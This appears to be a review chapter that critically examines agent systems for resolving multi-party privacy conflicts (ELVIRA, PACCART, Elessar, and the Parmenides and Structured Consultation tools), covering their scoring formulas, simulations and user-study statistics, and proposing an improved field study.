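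Multiplication is a poor way to combine the two scores. If a candidate demotes a person's values, so that *v* is −2, then raising *u* from 1 to 10 lowers the product from −2 to −20, and the agent would count a benefit to that person as a reason against the candidate. In the formula that Mosca and Such published first, two negative scores also multiply to a positive one, so being bad for somebody in both respects counted in an audience's favour. A later version of ELVIRA corrects the second fault but not the first. Putting the scores on a common scale and adding them would avoid both.

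The totals are also easy to manipulate. Suppose three people score sharing a photo with friends at 6, 4 and −8, and keeping it private at −3, −2 and 5. Sharing wins by 2 to 0. If the third person reports −12 instead of −8, sharing drops to −2 and the photo stays private. Even when everyone reports honestly, somebody with many close friends can move the total further than somebody with few, because utility adds up over viewers.

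### What argumentation does in ELVIRA

Argumentation comes in after the scoring. The uploader's agent fills in a version of the practical reasoning scheme: I should offer this audience, which the others will accept, which will produce this total score, and which will promote these values. It then asks three critical questions:

- Would another audience have a higher total?
- Would another audience with at least the same total promote people's values better?
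- Would anybody reject the offer?

ELVIRA assumes that everyone accepts the audience with the highest total, so that audience always passes the third question. The questions therefore give the same answer as sorting the audiences by total and breaking ties by value score. A person's ranking of values never decides whether an attack succeeds, as it would in a VAF. ELVIRA uses utilities and weighted values to choose the audience, and the argument scheme to organise the explanation.

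A system's explanation can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. In the developers' example, Alice, Bob and Charlie disagree about who should see a photo, and ELVIRA recommends a compromise. Alice loses two viewers she wanted, who would see an altered version at most, while Bob and Charlie each get one viewer they had left out. One version of the explanation tells Alice that everyone would compromise equally, that everyone's privacy would be preserved and that she would get her way. Alice might find this very satisfying, but she doesn't get the audience she asked for, and Charlie, who would rather share too narrowly than too widely, gets an unwanted viewer. ELVIRA describes a compromise as equal whenever nobody proposed the chosen audience, without measuring what each person gives up.

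### The ELVIRA simulations

The researchers compared ELVIRA with three simpler rules: choose the audience with the highest total utility, choose the one that best promotes people's values, or let the uploader decide. They used artificial networks of up to 2,500 people and three portions of the real Facebook network, the largest with 4,039 people.

The utility rule scored highest on utility, the value rule scored highest on values, and ELVIRA generally came second on both. On the Facebook networks, ELVIRA outperformed the uploader's choice with an effect size of 0.35 for utility and 1.60 for values. It trailed the utility rule by 0.29 on utility and the value rule by 0.38 on values.

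These results mainly confirm that the program does what its designers intended, because a rule that multiplies utility by value promotion should do fairly well on both. Only the links between people came from Facebook data. The researchers generated the closeness of friendships, the sharing preferences and the rankings of values at random, and the simulated people could not refuse or resent a recommendation.

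### The ELVIRA user studies

In the first user study, 64 people judged 192 conflicts. They imagined being one of the people in a photo and chose an audience for it, and a computer generated the preferences of two other people. They then compared three ways of presenting the recommendation: without reasons, with its benefits, or with an explanation of why their own choice would have been worse. Both types of explanation scored higher than no reasons on all eight questions of a satisfaction scale, and they did not differ significantly from each other overall.

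People tended to prefer hearing about the benefits when the recommendation matched their own choice, and the comparison when it didn't. The final version of ELVIRA switches between the two explanations accordingly. The evidence for this preference is thin, because only one of the eight questions showed a significant difference, and only among people who had got their own choice (p = 0.034). Among the others, the difference on that question was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

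The second study compared ELVIRA with the same three rules used in the simulations. The researchers recruited 470 people, excluded those who failed an attention check, and analysed responses from the remaining 335. Each person saw six imaginary conflicts, with recommendations from only one of the four systems. They rated how likely they and the others involved were to accept each recommendation.

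| | ELVIRA | Utility only | Values only | Uploader decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85 | 82 | 85 | 83 |
| Filled in a values questionnaire | yes | no | yes | no |
| Saw a tailored explanation | yes | no | no | no |
| Significantly less acceptable than ELVIRA | – | yes | no | yes |

Mosca and Such conclude that people find ELVIRA's recommendations more acceptable than those of existing approaches. The effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.25 for people's own acceptance and 0.29 and 0.30 for the acceptance they expected from others. The values questionnaire itself may explain the difference, because the table shows that ELVIRA beat only the two systems whose users had not filled it in. Answering 21 questions about what matters in life could make people more accommodating towards imagined friends. All participants should have filled in the questionnaire, whether or not their system used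 the answers.

The significance tests are also doubtful. With about 84 people in each group, none of these four effects would reach the usual 5 per cent level if they are measured in standard deviations, as such effects normally are. They would reach it easily if each person's six answers were treated as coming from six different people. Answers from one person tend to be similar, so treating them this way exaggerates the evidence.

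ELVIRA's clearest success was getting the best ratings for satisfaction with its output. But only its users got a tailored explanation, so the comparison has the same weakness as ArgRE's ratings and can't show that the explanation has to come from an argument scheme.

Adding utility to values didn't clearly help either, since participants found the value rule's recommendations about as acceptable as ELVIRA's. The researchers found that some groups preferred ELVIRA, including people over 40 and people who had been in such a conflict. However, they looked at many groups, and for some they counted differences with p-values as high as 0.1.

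The most useful result may be the 1,945 comments in which people explained their ratings. They most often mentioned the photo's content and the possible consequences of sharing it. One person worried about causing trouble between a bride and groom. ELVIRA's four values describe ways of compromising, so they can't represent this worry. In a VAF, it could be an argument with its own value, such as family peace, and the other people involved could answer it. The study's participants couldn't put such an argument to anyone.

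### PACCART and the cost of concealment

ELVIRA's agents have to share their scores, which reveal something about each person's preferences. *PACCART*, by Di Scala and Yolum, presents an agent that argues about shared content while revealing as little as possible. The agent builds its arguments in ASPIC+, the system that Wallner and colleagues combined with value filters, but it has no ranking of values. One agent defends a position and the other attacks it, and they take turns adding arguments until one can't or won't continue.

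Three settings control how much an agent reveals:

- *Scope* is how many useful arguments it considers adding on each turn.
- *Division* is how finely it sorts its information into levels, from the least sensitive to the most.
- *Dedication* is the chance that it will go down to the next level when the current one runs out. With four levels and a 75 per cent chance each time, it is willing to use the most sensitive level in 42 per cent of cases.

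Di Scala and Yolum tried 80 combinations of settings against one another in 200 generated disputes, a total of 1.28 million runs. Agents that added only their shortest useful argument each turn revealed less and won more often. Agents with finer levels or less dedication also revealed less but won less often. The agents withheld true information but didn't invent false information, so the experiment doesn't show whether lying would help them win.

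Agents that withhold information can make worse decisions. Ann and Ben chose the wrong hedge because each kept quiet about a fact that would have changed the other's mind. PACCART measures the share of disputes an agent wins and the share of its information it conceals, and neither measure would reveal such a mistake. And because one agent's win is the other's loss, a higher win rate doesn't mean that more conflicts end well.

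The researchers then matched the settings to five types of user and ran each type's agent against a realistic mix of opponents. The average of the win rate and the concealment rate was between 0.6 and 0.7 for every type, and Di Scala and Yolum conclude that PACCART treats users equitably. But the agent for the people who know and care most about privacy had the highest concealment rate and the lowest win rate. Such a person might keep their reasons for objecting to a photo private but still have the photo made public. The average obscures this tradeoff, which those users would be unlikely to accept.

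In a survey, 105 people read descriptions of the agent and rated how much they would trust it, from 1 to 5. The basic arguing agent scored 2.86. With concealment, matching to the user, teamwork and explanations added, it scored 3.47. When participants rated the unchanged basic agent again, after reading about the version with these additions, its score fell to 2.36. That drop of half a point is almost as large as the earlier gain of 0.61, so the ratings depend heavily on the order of the questions. None of the participants used the agent, and every version they rated relied on argumentation, so the survey can't show whether argumentation itself makes people trust the agent.

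### Elessar, which does not use arguments

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) deals with a similar conflict over sharing a person's location, which can also reveal where their companions are. Elessar starts from people's values, as a VAF does, but chooses with a formula for decisions with several criteria. In the paper's example, Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank has promised to let his mother, Grace, know where he is. He enjoys posting publicly, but Harold forbids it.

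Each person weights four values: pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. For each value, the agent calculates how far an option falls short of the best one available, scales the shortfall to between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the weight. It then considers both the total of these losses and the largest single loss. Grouping the published figures by person gives this table:

| Share with | Frank's loss | Harold's loss | Total | Largest loss on one value |
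|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

When the last two columns are equally important, Elessar shares only with Grace. Ajmeri and colleagues present this as an application of the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which aims to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The table doesn't quite support that description, because Frank's loss of 5 is the largest that either person suffers under any option. It counts as small in the formula because it is spread over pleasure, recognition and security, while Harold's loss is all in privacy.

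The decision still seems right, but now because Harold's objection is stronger than any one of Frank's. The home robot made the same kind of comparison when it decided whether to reveal the smoker's secret. Frank could understand and dispute that reason much more easily than a formula. In cases like this, argumentation might add something to Elessar even if it never changed a decision.

To test Elessar, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students and created 580 simulated people with the students' preferences. They compared Elessar with following the user's own wishes, choosing the most restrictive option, and choosing the most popular option.

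| Rule | Average experience | Worst individual experience |
|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 |
| User's own wishes | 1.226 | −1.138 |
| Most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 |
| Most popular option | 1.276 | −1.154 |

Elessar improved the average only slightly over choosing the most popular option, but it halved the worst result. In a simulated society where most people were casual about privacy, the most popular option had a slightly higher average (1.387 against 1.383), but Elessar still had the best worst-case result. The most restrictive option did worst on both measures, so sharing less is not always the safe default.

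This is good evidence that giving some weight to the largest loss protects people who would otherwise do badly. It is weaker evidence about how satisfied people would actually be, because the researchers set the utilities to match the students' answers. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may experience a decision differently from how they imagine it in a survey.

### Parmenides and the Structured Consultation Tool

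The University of Liverpool's tools were meant for real political disagreements. The Parmenides website describes a forum where a government presents a policy and the public, or a chosen group, responds. *Political Engagement Through Tools for Argumentation*, by Cartwright and Atkinson, describes debates about the 2003 Iraq War and fox hunting.

The fox-hunting debate came from a petition to repeal Britain's hunting ban, which 43,867 people had signed. The petition combined claims about jobs, animal welfare, prejudice and politics, so a signature didn't show which claims the signer believed. Parmenides split the case into five arguments, based on prosperity, animal welfare, equality, consistency and tolerance. People who disagreed with the case answered questions about each part of it and then built their own position from menus. An administrator could see on a graph which parts people rejected.

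Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Wyner, in *Using Argumentation to Structure E-Participation in Policy Making*, describe the later Structured Consultation Tool, which asks mostly yes-or-no questions on five screens:

1. Are the facts right?
2. Would the goals promote the stated values?
3. Would the policy have the stated consequences?
4. Would something else work better?
5. Are these the right values, and how would you rank them?

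In the speed camera example, a government could find out whether opponents object to losing privacy or doubt that cameras slow drivers down. If someone disputes a fact, the tool shows them supporting evidence, and they record whether they accept it. Researchers could use these answers to measure how often the evidence changes people's minds.

Neither the Structured Consultation Tool nor the Critique Tool settles a conflict, because the participants never negotiate with one another and the government makes the decision. A report on snurb.info of a 2009 talk calls the system a consultation tool rather than a debating tool, since people couldn't introduce their own evidence or counter-arguments. Users of early versions of the Structured Consultation Tool liked its aims and found it easy to learn, but they also wanted to make their own proposals, so the Critique Tool lets them. Bench-Capon and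 colleagues describe these evaluations as small and don't say how many people took part. They thought both tools still needed to be tested on a live policy issue.

### A better test

Most of the weaknesses in these studies have simple remedies. The participants in the photo studies imagined their conflicts, so they had nothing to lose by being generous and nobody could argue back. ELVIRA and Elessar each used four values that the researchers had chosen. The participants gave their ratings right after reading the advice, before anyone had to live with it. Mirsky and colleagues accept simulated partners as a way to explore conditions and find failures, but not as a substitute for evidence from people about trust.

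A researcher could instead recruit groups of friends who already disagree about a real photo. Everyone would fill in the same questionnaire and could add their own arguments and values. The researcher would then assign each group at random to one of four conditions:

- a recommendation with an explanation based on arguments
- the same recommendation with a plain explanation of the same length
- a majority vote
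- no help at all

Comparing the two explanations would isolate what the argument-based one adds. To show whether argumentation leads to better decisions, a separate test would compare recommendations from a value-based argumentation framework with those from a utility formula, giving equally good explanations for both.

The study would need about 175 people in each condition to detect an effect of 0.3, the largest that ELVIRA had on acceptance, and more if friends tend to answer alike. A month later, the researcher would ask each friend separately whether they still accept the result, and check whether the photo is still up and who can see it. The study needs the groups without help because many friends would have resolved the conflict by themselves.
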